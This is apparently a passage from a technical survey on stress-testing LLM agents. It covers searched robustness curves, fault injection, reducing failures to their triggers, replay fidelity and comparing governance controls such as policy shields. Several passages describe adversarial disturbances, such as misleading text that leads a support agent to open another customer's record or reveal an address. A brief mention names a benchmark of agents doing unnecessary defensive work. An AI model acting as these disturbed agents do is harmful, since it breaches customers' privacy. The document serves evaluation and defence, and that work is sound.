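Trying every possible disturbance is rarely practical. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) note in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* that eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations. Running them all would take more than 20 days at five seconds per test. Their program describes each test as a list of features, such as the type of restaurant wanted or the politeness of the request. An evolutionary algorithm recombines and alters the most promising lists, and a language model turns each list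 into a request.

In over a million tests, the guided searches found substantially more failures than random testing in nearly all of the 18 configurations. A version that also rewarded variety found fewer failures but more kinds of failure. The tests covered safety questions, in-car navigation and in-car controls, so the advantage may differ for agents on long tasks.

For the support agent with the policy shield, the evaluators plot two categories of ten tasks, with five fresh seeds per task:

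| Budget (invented results) | Tool use, random | Tool use, searched | Policy-constrained, random | Policy-constrained, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% | 76% | 76% |
| 1 | 84% | 74% | 76% | 58% |
| 2 | 82% | 66% | 72% | 36% |
| 3 | 78% | 60% | 74% | 38% |

The random curve for policy-constrained tasks is almost flat, but the searched curve falls by half. As in the nominal results, the intervals are wide because each category has only ten tasks. At budget 2, the intervals for the searched curves are about 41% to 85% for tool use and 17% to 61% for policy-constrained tasks.

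The search accounts for most of the runs. With 50 trial runs per task and budget, it takes 20 × 3 × 50 = 3,000 runs. Plotting the two curves at the three non-zero budgets takes another 600.

Real tasks can differ just as much in how they respond to faults. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* reports that, between low and high fault levels, an ordinary agent's success fell from 92% to 64% on a customer-activation task but only from 100% to 96% on an invoice task. The average of the two would fall from 96% to 80%, which doesn't match the drop on either task.

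### Why a searched curve is only an upper limit

For each task, the true worst case is the lowest chance of success that any affordable disturbance can produce. The disturbance that a search finds may be as damaging as the worst one, but it cannot be more damaging. Averaged over tasks,

true worst-case success ≤ expected success under the disturbances found

The fresh runs estimate the right-hand side. Their interval accounts for chance variation but not for disturbances the search missed, so in the invented example, the true worst case for policy-constrained tasks at budget 2 could be far below 17%.

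True worst-case success also can't rise with the budget, because any disturbance allowed at budget 2 is also allowed at budget 3. The rise from 36% to 38% in the invented example is one run in 50 and could easily be chance. A rise of 15 points would suggest that the search at budget 3 had missed disturbances as damaging as those found at budget 2. Evaluators can guard against this by adding the disturbances found at smaller budgets to the candidates at each larger one. A random curve may legitimately rise, because draws at a larger budget can include more of the disturbances that the agent handles well.

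The search in the March 2026 proposal looks for contract violations, but the R(B) curve plots task success. A misleading paragraph might get the support agent to open another customer's record and still leave the reply correct. A search that favours such paragraphs will overestimate worst-case success. Evaluators should either run a second search aimed at task failure or plot the contract-failure rate against the budget alongside R(B).

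#### Reporting the search effort

A weak search for attacks makes an agent look more robust than it is. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore plots a second curve for image classifiers, showing accuracy against the effort put into the attack. If one classifier's accuracy drops to zero after 10 rounds of attack and another's after 100, the second is more resistant, although both have the same worst-case accuracy.

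Evaluators of agents can do the same at a single budget. Suppose that searched success on the policy-constrained tasks at budget 2 is 52% after 25 trial runs per task, 36% after 50, 34% after 100 and 34% after 200. The curve has levelled off, so a longer search of the same kind would probably add little. If success had instead fallen to 20% after 100, the published 36% would mainly reflect when the evaluators stopped searching. The 2019 checklist includes a similar test, in which doubling the number of rounds should not make an attack more successful.

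A report should state the search method, the number of trial runs per task and what information the search could use. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists unequal computing budgets among the reasons that published tests of image attacks are hard to compare. Evaluators comparing two agents need to run a separate search for each, because disturbances chosen to hurt one may not hurt the other, and to put the same effort into both searches.

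### Lessons from image classifiers

Robustness curves come from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after pixel changes that people barely notice. Researchers usually reported the error rate at one or a few sizes of change. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the error rate across the whole range of sizes instead.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that their ranking depended on the perturbation size. Adversarial training had the lowest error at the smallest of three sizes (38%) and the highest at the largest (92%). Of 22 recent conference papers on the subject, 12 gave results for a single size.

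Some of their curves also bent near the size of change the training method targeted, which is a possible sign of overfitting. A team that tunes an agent on disturbances up to budget 2 could get a similar bend, so the curve should extend past the budget used in development.

Weak tests were a recurring problem in this research. Many attacks follow the classifier's gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the result. Some defences distorted the gradients, so these attacks failed, but attackers who used other information could still get through. The 2019 checklist offers several ways to catch a weak test, and two of them also work for agents:

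- Searched disturbances should do more damage than random ones of the same size.
- With very large disturbances, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. For most agent tasks that is close to zero. If an agent still succeeds when every tool returns nonsense, the disturbances may not be reaching it, or the tasks may not need the tools.

According to the checklist, passing these checks does not prove that a test is strong. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes curves from practical attacks on classifiers as estimates. Agents are harder to test because there is no agreed way to measure the size of a change that combines reworded emails with failed services.

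### When two curves cross

Suppose that evaluators have searched curves for two invented agents:

| Budget | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

A is better at small budgets and B at large ones. With straight lines between the points, the curves cross at a budget of about 1.2.

The proposal suggests summarising a curve by the area under it. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the mean height, which is easier to read. Over budgets 0 to 3 it is

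A: (0.90/2 + 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.30/2) / 3 = 0.65

B: (0.80/2 + 0.76 + 0.70 + 0.62/2) / 3 = 0.72

so B wins. Over 0 to 1, A wins by 0.85 to 0.78, and over 0 to 2 they are almost level, at 0.76 each. An evaluator who picks the range after seeing the curves can pick the winner. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) makes a related point about a measure of this kind, which is informative only if every comparison uses the same maximum disturbance.

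The straight lines between tested budgets are also a guess. A worst-case curve can only fall, but it may drop suddenly just after one budget or just before the next. Even if all eight figures were exact, A's mean height could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75 and B's from 0.69 to 0.75.

A high starting point also increases the area under the curve, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* notes. A curve that falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.70 has a mean height of 0.80, higher than a curve that stays at 0.75. To judge how well an agent withstands disturbance, readers should also look at the drop from R(0).

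Another approach is to start from the lowest success rate the deployer can accept. If that is 0.70, A is acceptable up to a budget of about 1.4 and B up to 2. If it is 0.78, A is acceptable up to about 1.1 and B only up to 0.5. These results don't depend on the width of the graph.

Differences at the far end of a curve may mean little. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) disturbed the agents' models, for instance by storing each number in only 4 bits. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, success fell to single digits for every training method, and the gaps between methods became less informative. Including many such budgets in the area under the curve makes different agents look alike.

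### ReliabilityBench and its surface

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) extends the curve to a surface, R(k, ε, λ), which gives pass^k when the evaluator rewords the task to degree ε and injects faults at level λ. The surface can show combined effects, such as an agent that copes with either rewording or faults alone but not with both at once.

The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two agent designs. Each agent attempted every task twice at each combination of three rewording levels and two fault levels, for a total of 480 runs per model. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the strongest rewording tested.

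These percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160. Each task contributes eight of the 160 runs, so two tasks that became difficult when reworded could account for all 14 lost successes. The drop shows that rewording can matter but is a poor estimate of how much it matters on other tasks.

The surface also has few measured points, and two fault levels are not enough to show whether success declines steadily or drops suddenly. Gupta defines the volume under the surface over levels from 0 to 1, but the tests stopped at 0.2. The levels are also inconsistent within the paper, since the definitions put paraphrasing at 0.3 but the experiments include it at 0.2.

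One plotted value may be mislabelled. Gupta gives the best point as 96.88% for k = 2, but 20 tasks and two designs make 40 pairs of runs, so any percentage of pairs must be a multiple of 2.5%. The value is probably a success rate over single runs.

Gupta also concludes that one design recovers from faults better than the other. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, while Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). The 95% interval for the difference is

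0.135 ± 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 47 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 52) ≈ 0.135 ± 0.170

or roughly −3 to +31 points. ReAct may recover much better, but the data are also compatible with no difference or a slight advantage for Reflexion. The true interval is probably wider, because several faults can come from the same task.

### Success as faults become more frequent

Several 2026 studies measured success at more than two fault levels. They injected faults at random and did not search for the worst ones, so their results resemble random curves, with the fault level on the horizontal axis instead of a cost.

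*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tested five recovery methods on 100 tasks at six fault levels, for a total of 9,000 runs. The levels ranged from no faults to a 0.5 setting applied at each eligible tool step. The "self-healing" design diagnoses the type of fault, picks a matching response and checks the result.

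| Recovery design | Success, levels 0 to 0.3 | Success, levels 0.4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 80.4% | 49.3% |
| Retry only | 98.4% | 86.7% |
| Repeated reasoning and acting | 98.3% | 85.7% |
| Start again with a new plan | 98.2% | 85.2% |
| Self-healing | 99.6% | 97.3% |

Self-healing beat simple retries by 1.2 points at the lower levels and by 10.6 points at the higher ones. An evaluation that stopped at 0.3 would have given little reason to prefer it. However, these runs used scripted tools and no live model, so they test the recovery logic, not an agent's judgement. In a small test with a live model, all three designs tested succeeded in 30 of 30 runs, so the test was too easy to rank them.

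Ye and colleagues tested live models on *Claw-Eval*, with the chance of a fault on each tool call set to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The largest fall in pass^3 over that range was 24 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, pass^3 fell from about 71% to 56.5%, while pass@3 fell only from about 81% to 77%. A robustness curve therefore needs to be labelled with the measure of success it plots.

The 0.6 setting is also milder than it sounds. Of the injected faults, 30% only delayed the reply by two to four seconds, so 42% of calls returned an error. Three attempts in a row would all return errors about 7% of the time.

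*OccuBench* (2026) varied the number of fault events in a run and the number of consecutive calls that each event affected. Claude Opus 4.6 gave these results on 382 simulated professional tasks:

| Fault events × calls per event | Calls affected | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | 2 | 71.5% |
| 2 × 1 | 2 | 67.8% |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 63.9% |
| 4 × 2 | 8 | 60.2% |
| 2 × 4 | 8 | 57.9% |

Success falls as the total number of affected calls rises. How the faults are grouped seems to matter less, and the differences in success between settings with the same total could be due to chance. For these temporary faults, the total number of affected calls would be a reasonable horizontal axis.

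A small rise in success rate when errors are injected needs no special explanation. When *OccuBench* injected only visible errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 72.3% to 73.3%, a difference of about four tasks.

A bigger concern is that a language model simulates the tools in this benchmark. Without any faults, eight agents averaged 67.9% with one model as the simulator and 29.3% with another, which sometimes invented rooms or rules that were not in the task. That gap is far larger than the effect of any fault setting in the table, so a curve from a simulated environment is hard to interpret unless the report names the simulator.

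## Publishing short counterexamples that others can reproduce

A point on a searched robustness curve is an average over many runs. Engineers who want to fix the agent need to see individual failures, which counterexamples provide.

Besides the trigger, the first contract broken and the steps around the breach, Paduraru and colleagues would store a replay record with the seed, the tool outputs, any retrieved documents and the fault schedule. Readers need the task, the configuration and the recurrence rate as well. A search for damaging disturbances might produce this example for the support agent:

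| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Tool-use task 7: a customer asks where a parcel is |
| Configuration | Policy shield; full configuration record attached |
| Trigger | The customer signs with initials only, and the database reply lacks postcodes |
| First contract broken | "Open only the record of the customer who wrote", at step 5 |
| Steps around the breach | 3: the agent searches for the initials and surname. 4: the database returns two customers, with email addresses but no postcodes. 5: the agent opens the wrong customer's record. 6: it looks up that customer's parcel |
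| Seed | 3 |
| Recorded outputs | All model messages and tool replies, attached |
| Fault schedule | Remove the postcode field from the first search reply |
| Recurrence | 9 of 10 fresh runs with the trigger; 0 of 10 without it |

The published steps should start early enough to show what information the agent had. The reply in step 4 included both email addresses, so the agent could have told the two customers apart. Without that step, readers might think it had to guess.

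### Which contracts break, and at which step

A few examples cannot show which problems are most common, so the proposal pairs them with the violation profile, which ranks contracts by

violation rate = runs that broke the contract / all runs

If several agents work together, the profile also shows which of them acted at the first breach. The 200 nominal runs with the policy shield give this profile:

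| Contract (invented results) | Severity | Runs that broke it | Median step of first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date in the draft comes from a tool result | Soft | 18 (9%) | 9 |
| Remaining work falls at least once in any 8 steps | Soft | 11 (5.5%) | 15 |
| Open only the record of the customer who wrote | Hard | 6 (3%) | 4 |
| Send no change to the customer database | Hard | 3 (1.5%) | 6 |

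The rates don't add up to the contract-failure rate because some runs broke two contracts. The table counts 38 breaches, but only 31 runs (15.5%) were contract failures.

Ranking violations by frequency puts an unsupported date above a privacy breach, so the proposal separates hard violations from soft ones. The step numbers help engineers decide where to add a check. For example, the agent usually opens the wrong record at step 4, before it has drafted anything, so a check on the final draft would come too late.

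A contract that covers several steps breaks some time after the problem starts. If the progress contract breaks at step 15, the agent stopped making progress around step 7.

### Cutting a failure down to its trigger

A failing run may include several disturbances that had nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging removes them automatically. In *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) used it on a web browser that crashed after 95 user actions, and reduced these to 3 that were enough to cause the crash.

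The method splits the list of disturbances into two halves and tests each. If one half still causes the failure, it discards the other and repeats the process on the half that remains. If neither does, it splits the list into smaller parts, testing each part alone and then the whole list without that part. It stops when removing any single remaining item makes the failure disappear.

Suppose the support agent opened the wrong record in a run with four disturbances: an extra paragraph about an old order (A), the missing postcodes (B), a slow shipping service (C) and the initials (D).

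| Invented test | Disturbances applied | Same contract broken? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | No | Test the other half |
| 2 | C and D | No | Split into single disturbances |
| 3 to 6 | A, B, C and D, each alone | No | Leave out one at a time |
| 7 | B, C and D | Yes | Discard A |
| 8 | B and D | Yes | Discard C |

Neither B nor D was enough alone in tests 4 and 6, so the reduction is complete. The result is "1-minimal", meaning that no single item can be removed. It may not be the smallest possible trigger, because removing several items at once could reveal a smaller one. In the worst case, the method takes *n*² + 3*n* tests for *n* items, but it usually needs far fewer. Hildebrandt and Zeller's example reduces eight items to three in 19 tests, although there are 254 ways to leave out some but not all of the eight.

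The question in the third column has to be about the same contract throughout the reduction. Otherwise, a reduction that starts with a privacy breach can end with an unrelated wrong date. Hildebrandt and Zeller allow a third answer, "unresolved", which suits runs that become invalid or break only a different contract.

#### When the failure doesn't happen every time

Classical delta debugging tests each candidate once. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that an agent may succeed or fail on a single run by chance. A chance success could make the method keep a disturbance that doesn't matter, and a chance failure could make it discard one that does.

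Evaluators can run each candidate five times and accept it if at least three runs break the contract. A candidate that causes the failure in 80% of runs passes this test 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single run. A candidate that causes it in 10% of runs passes 0.9% of the time instead of 10%. The eight tests above would then take 40 runs. The threshold has to suit how often the original failure occurs. If the full list of disturbances causes the failure in only 30% of runs, an equally effective shorter list would pass just 16% of the time.

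Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) use a more elaborate version in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. They run the original test repeatedly, group the failures by type and choose one group, by default the largest. They accept a shorter test if repeated runs produce that type of failure often enough and with similar measurements. Because chance affects these decisions, they don't claim that the result is 1-minimal.

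The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the discarded parts had added random variation. The systems tested were a lift controller, a small rover and a robot arm, so it is unclear whether shortening tests also makes the failures of tool-using language agents easier to reproduce.

As with a searched curve, the published recurrence rate should come from fresh runs. Even then, ten runs give only a rough figure. The 95% Wilson interval is about 60% to 98% for nine recurrences in ten runs with the trigger, and 0% to 28% for zero in ten without it. The intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that the trigger matters on this task, but saying the agent "fails 90% of the time" would be too precise.

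#### Shortening the trace itself

Evaluators can also shorten the list of steps the agent took. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 298 failed runs of a coding agent. A language model proposed which steps to keep, and a program carried out those steps in a fresh copy of the task. The agent then continued on its own until it stopped. The researchers accepted a shortened run only if it failed exactly the same software tests as the original.

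The median failed trace shrank from 129 steps to 8, and 78.9% of the traces had an acceptable shorter version. One 103-step run failed 14 tests. The first proposed version kept 8 steps and the second kept 12, but each reproduced only 5 of the 14 failures. A different set of 12 steps reproduced all 14. If any failure had been accepted, the search would have stopped at the first proposed version, and the published example would have shown a different problem.

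The agent runs live after the last step kept in a shortened trace, so if it fails again, the replay shows only that the kept steps were enough to reproduce the failure that time. Those steps may not have caused the failure, since the agent might make the same mistake after almost any start.

### What each kind of replay can prove

Someone who receives a counterexample can reproduce it in three ways.

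| Method | What stays as recorded | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the recorded outputs | Every model and tool output | The recorded actions break the contract | How often a live agent would take those actions |
| Restore a state and continue live | Everything before a chosen step | Whether the agent can fail again from that point, and how often | How often a run reaches that point |
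| Rerun from the start | The task, configuration and disturbances | How often the failure recurs in whole runs | Which step caused it |

#### Replaying recorded outputs

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision, and can replay a run by returning the recorded outputs. Chawla and Koul tested it on six recorded failures, including a refund of the wrong amount and the deletion of a production file. Over 20 repetitions, every replay matched its recording and made no model calls.

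This is a test of the recording tool. The test's six agents used simulated model calls that always gave the same answer, so the result doesn't show how often a real model would repeat its mistake. Replaying outputs is still the best way to let a reader check that a contract was broken.

#### Continuing live or starting again

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, compared the other two methods. They ran 200 web tasks on each of three systems of cooperating agents and collected 536 failures from the 600 runs. They tried to reproduce each failure three times with each method. To restore a state, their program restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded outputs, checking that every request matches the record. It switches to live calls at the step where people had located the failure.

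| Result for the 536 failures | Rerun from the start | Restore and continue live |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reproduced the same failure | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Failures reproduced in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

The model ran at temperature 0 throughout. The gain from restoring rose from about 10 percentage points when the program could reuse two or three recorded steps to about 26 when it could reuse nine or more. Most of the failures (71%) came after only two or three steps.

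Restoring the starting state exactly doesn't control what happens afterwards. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the same request during the replay because it had received too many requests. Replaying a recorded copy of the original reply would have prevented the difference.

A language model judged whether each failure was the same as the original. In a check of 72 of its verdicts, people confirmed five errors, all real reproductions that the model had missed. Both rates may therefore be slightly too low.

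A successful rerun doesn't prove that anyone has fixed the problem. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. Success can also come from a guess. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the original run failed because the agents couldn't get the weather data. In a rerun, they still couldn't get the data, but they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, which was the accepted answer.

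#### Checking that the replay is faithful

Whether a replay counts as faithful depends on what the evaluators compare. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code from all 71 failures in an old set of runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps. They made 284 replays without calling a model, half with the declared settings and half with the random-number generator also reset before every interaction.

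| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator also reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The remaining case in the last row ran out of time, so its result is unknown. With the same settings, a report could claim that either 59% or 99% of the failures were reproducible. Most of the gap came from printed text about when login tokens expire. That text doesn't affect a fixed list of recorded commands, but a live agent might read it and act differently.

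In one case, two replays passed the strictest check in the table even though their login credentials and random-number states differed. The same password-reset request then got the same reply in both but wrote different data to the database. In a separate test, one replay still accepted an old login token after logout and the other rejected it. Evaluators who want to continue a run from a restored state should therefore save its credentials and random-number generator state, as well as its files and databases.

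### Blaming an earlier step

Counterexamples often come with an explanation, such as "the agent opened the wrong record because it had misread the name at step 3". People usually get these explanations by reading the trace, but this method is unreliable. Wang and colleagues took 1,354 runs that had failed after one fault was planted in each, and asked a language model to find the fault. The model's suggestions included the correct type of fault 98.7% of the time, but it named the exact step only 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time. A visible mistake may also be harmless. Of 3,868 faults that the researchers planted in successful runs, only 35.7% made the run fail.

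*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. Anyone who blames part of an agent's history for a failure should restore the state at that point, change only that part, and let the agent continue. They could correct an error, attribute the same text to a different source, or replace the text with neutral text of equal length. They should then compare the results with continuations from the unedited history.

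Suppose the support agent wrote the wrong surname in its notes at step 3. The evaluators restore the state just before step 5 and run the agent from there 20 times with the original note and 20 times with a corrected one. If the agent opens the wrong record in 18 runs with the original note and 5 runs with the corrected one, the note contributed to the failure but doesn't fully explain it. If the error had also changed the database, correcting the note wouldn't undo that change, and the evaluators would have to restore an earlier state.

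The proposal also requires evidence that the restored state behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by running a fixed list of actions, with no model, from 24 saved states in an environment where tools fail at random. The saved and restored copies had identical digital fingerprints, but the restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

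Evaluators have to compare a restored run with the original, step by step, to detect this problem. Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed it, because five copies of each state always matched. Comparing final grades would not have revealed it either, because they never differed from the original run's.

Exact agreement may be impossible when a provider hosts the model, in which case Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept repeated continuations whose overall results agree within a margin set in advance. They have not yet applied their full standard to a real agent failure, so the resources it requires are unknown. Researchers who can't meet the standard can still publish the counterexample and describe their explanation as a guess.

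### Why an example can't show how common a failure is

A counterexample proves that a failure can happen, but its recurrence rate applies only when the trigger is present. Suppose that 1 email in 2,000 has initials that match two customers, and the database omits postcodes in 1 lookup in 100. If these are independent, the trigger, which requires both, occurs in 1 email in 200,000. With a recurrence rate of 90%, it would cause a wrong lookup about once in 220,000 emails. The invented agent broke the same contract in 3% of its nominal runs, so fixing only this case would barely change its overall record.

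Readers also need to know how the evaluators chose the examples. Liu and Lu included every failure in their AppWorld set, so their counts describe the whole set. For a second benchmark, they picked 12 cases to cover different tools and warned that these could not show how common replay problems are. Luan and colleagues fixed their 200 tasks before running any of them, so they could not choose tasks that suited their method.

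For the support agent, the evaluators could write: "The search found 14 failing sets of disturbances. We discarded 5 that recurred in fewer than half of ten runs, and for each hard contract we publish the remaining example that needs the least disturbance." Without the second sentence, readers would not know that the published failures are unusually repeatable. One version of the search in the March 2026 proposal encourages the same bias by penalising disturbances whose effects vary between runs. This makes the examples easier to reproduce but hides intermittent failures, which may be harder to fix. A report should at least list the failures that the evaluators could not reliably reproduce.

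### Removing private and dangerous details

A full trace can contain customers' names, passwords and internal documents. Paduraru and colleagues would allow hashes in place of such details. Hashing protects a long random identifier well, but not a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

Chawla and Koul's tool removes secrets before it saves a recording, so no unredacted copy remains on disk. The tool keeps the structure that later tests rely on. That structure matters in the wrong-record example because the failure depends on two customers having the same initials and surname, and would probably disappear if evaluators replaced both names with "[removed]". They should instead invent two new names that match in the same way, then rerun the redacted version and publish how often the failure recurs.

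Some examples are dangerous to publish because others can reuse them. If an email tricks the support agent into revealing an address, the same wording may work on other companies' agents. Evaluators can publish which contract the agent broke, the general type of attack and how often the failure recurs, but give the exact text only to the developer and to reviewers who agree to keep it private. The report should then state that the public can't reproduce this example.

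Benchmark owners may also restrict what evaluators can release. Liu and Lu kept their full archive private because it contained protected benchmark material, but prepared summary tables, redacted programs and exact version numbers to accompany the paper.

### Turning examples into regression tests

A regression test checks whether a change has brought back an old failure or broken something that used to work. How to build one from a counterexample depends on what the developers changed.

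#### Changes to tools or policy

If the developers changed a tool or a policy check, the test can replay the recorded model outputs and run only the changed part live. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay. In one of their six incidents, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the agent passed the amount to the trading tool as a number of shares. The tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test sends the same mistaken request to the current tool and passes only if the tool blocks it.

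In all six incidents, these tests failed the faulty code and passed both the corrected code and harmless edits. Tests that replayed every output failed all three versions because they returned the recorded bad result without running the tool.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them, while the tests that replayed every output detected none. No undetected alteration let the recorded unsafe action through. No test based on these recordings could have detected 110 of the alterations, because they either affected only code that the recorded input never reached or left the decision on that input unchanged. A test built from one incident guards against that incident but may miss a close variant.

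#### Changes to the model or prompts

Recorded model outputs can't test a new model or prompt, so the agent has to run live several times. If the old version failed in 9 of 10 runs and the new one fails in none of 10, the new version is clearly better, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 28%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 73 runs without a failure.

Paduraru and colleagues summarise a whole test suite with

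regression rate = tasks that passed before and fail now / tasks that passed before

where a pass requires both task success and no broken contracts. With one run per task, chance alone can make this rate very high. The 54 successful runs that Luan and colleagues repeated show by how much. The agents hadn't changed, yet 52% of the repeated attempts failed, and a developer testing a new version could easily have blamed the update. Evaluators should therefore rerun the old version too and compare its regression rate with the new version's.

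#### Keeping the suite small

Under the proposal, each stored failure has labels for the first contract broken and its severity, the type of action, the part of the system affected, the action's risk level and the kind of disturbance. Developers then keep the smallest set of examples that covers every serious contract broken so far, plus a few ordinary tasks to catch a general drop in quality. If nine examples all involve opening the wrong record after a partial database reply, one or two are probably enough.

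Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, recommended reducing every failure automatically as soon as a test finds it. This takes few resources for ordinary software, but each reduction for an agent can take dozens of live runs, so most teams will have to start with the failures that break hard contracts.

Stored tests also go out of date. If a new version of the agent calls the customer database twice where the old one called it once, the recording has no reply for the second call. Chawla and Koul's tool stops with an error when the number of calls changes, so the developers know to make a new recording. It does not detect when the same calls happen in a different order, so a test can still pass on a run that no longer resembles the original failure.

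## Comparing governance variants from their reports

A regression suite compares an agent with its own earlier version. A deployer choosing how to govern an agent has to compare versions that differ only in their controls. The March 2026 proposal lists four governance variants as a minimum set:

| Variant | What happens to a proposed tool call |
|---|---|
| No governance | The program executes it directly |
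| Policy shield | A check allows, rewrites or blocks it |
| Shield with limited permissions | The same check applies, and each agent can call only the services, endpoints and parameter ranges on its own list |
| Shield with risk-based routing | The same check applies, and after signs of trouble the call faces a stricter check or needs approval from a verifier or a person |

The routing variant can use a trust score between 0 and 1 that summarises how well an agent has recently kept its contracts. Paduraru and colleagues describe the score as a practical signal, not a security guarantee. If trust carries over between runs, a breach on one task changes how the system treats the next, so the results depend on the order of the tasks. Evaluators can reset the score before every run, but routing may then have too little history to act on. If they don't reset it, they should treat a whole sequence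 of tasks as one observation.

The proposal doesn't specify whether the routing variant keeps the limited permissions. If it drops them, the last two variants differ in two ways, and readers can't attribute a gap between their results to either difference.

Testing controls one at a time can also mislead when they overlap. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested an agent with a stated purpose, a limit on its queries and a final check on its actions. Without the query limit, the agent retrieved records outside its scope in 11 of 15 runs but did not act on them. When the stated purpose was also removed, the agent tried to send to ineligible recipients 2 to 12 times per run, and the final check refused every attempt. A table of harmful effects would make each control look unnecessary, because the others prevented the harm. Step counts did differ, at 38 to 51 with only the final check and 19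 to 25 with all three controls.

Governance policies can advise an agent as well as restrict it. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), an agent succeeded in 46.2% of runs with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five, over 26 tasks with three runs each. Some policies restricted the agent, but others warned it about unreliable services or explained which tools to choose. Readers need the text of the policies to tell how much of such a gain comes from restrictions and how much from better instructions.

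### What to hold fixed

The model, tasks, seeds, fault schedules, budgets and graders should be the same for every variant. The permissions, policy rules, routing and messages the agent receives after a blocked action may change.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, faced a similar problem when they compared six scaffolds. They distinguish locked, shared and native conditions. Locked conditions follow rules set in advance, and shared conditions, such as the model, have one value throughout a comparison. Native conditions belong to the systems under test, so the evaluators record them without changing them. In a governance comparison, the permissions and policy checks are native. Zhang and colleagues also inspect the requests sent to the model provider, because two scaffolds with the same declared settings can send different requests. A policy layer that adds text to the prompt could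 cause the same discrepancy.

Governance uses resources, so comparisons need to account for budgets. A verifier agent makes extra model calls, which might improve the results even if the routing rules were useless. Zhu and Cai recommend giving a multi-agent system and a strong single agent the same total budget for model use and tools when comparing them. The same rule would suit the routing variant.

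Removing a control sometimes forces another change. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for electricity-grid control rooms. The governed version has to cite identifiers for facts the system has processed. The version without governance receives raw tool outputs, so it is prompted to answer directly. A second baseline keeps the governance but replaces the language model with fixed rules for choosing tools, which shows what the model contributes. Evaluators should list any changes they could not avoid.

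A comparison is cleaner when only the method of deciding varies. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave the same facts to logical rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model, and required the same form of answer from each. All three judged all 20 runtime scenarios correctly, so the scenarios were too easy to rank the methods.

### The paired comparison

The two variants of the invented support agent attempted the same 40 tasks, so the evaluators can compare them task by task. They average the five runs of each task under each variant, subtract one average from the other, and work with the 40 differences. The mean difference is 17 points. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45, the 95% interval is

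0.17 ± 1.96 × 0.45 / √40 ≈ 0.17 ± 0.14

or about 3 to 31 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give roughly 0 to 34. Pairing helps because some tasks are hard under both variants, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. It helps only a little here because the shield also changes which tasks succeed.

*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, uses the same approach with 200 task pairs. It averages three runs under each condition, then resamples complete pairs to get its intervals.

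The smallest difference that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting, according to *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), is

2.80 × *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of tasks. For the support agent this is 20 points. Even if the true gain were exactly 17 points, a repeat of the evaluation would reach statistical significance only about two times in three. Detecting a 10-point gain reliably would take about 159 tasks.

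The interval also depends on the mix of tasks. Without the misuse tasks, the gain is only 2 points. With a standard deviation of 0.35 over the other 30 tasks, the interval for that gain would be about −11 to +15 points.

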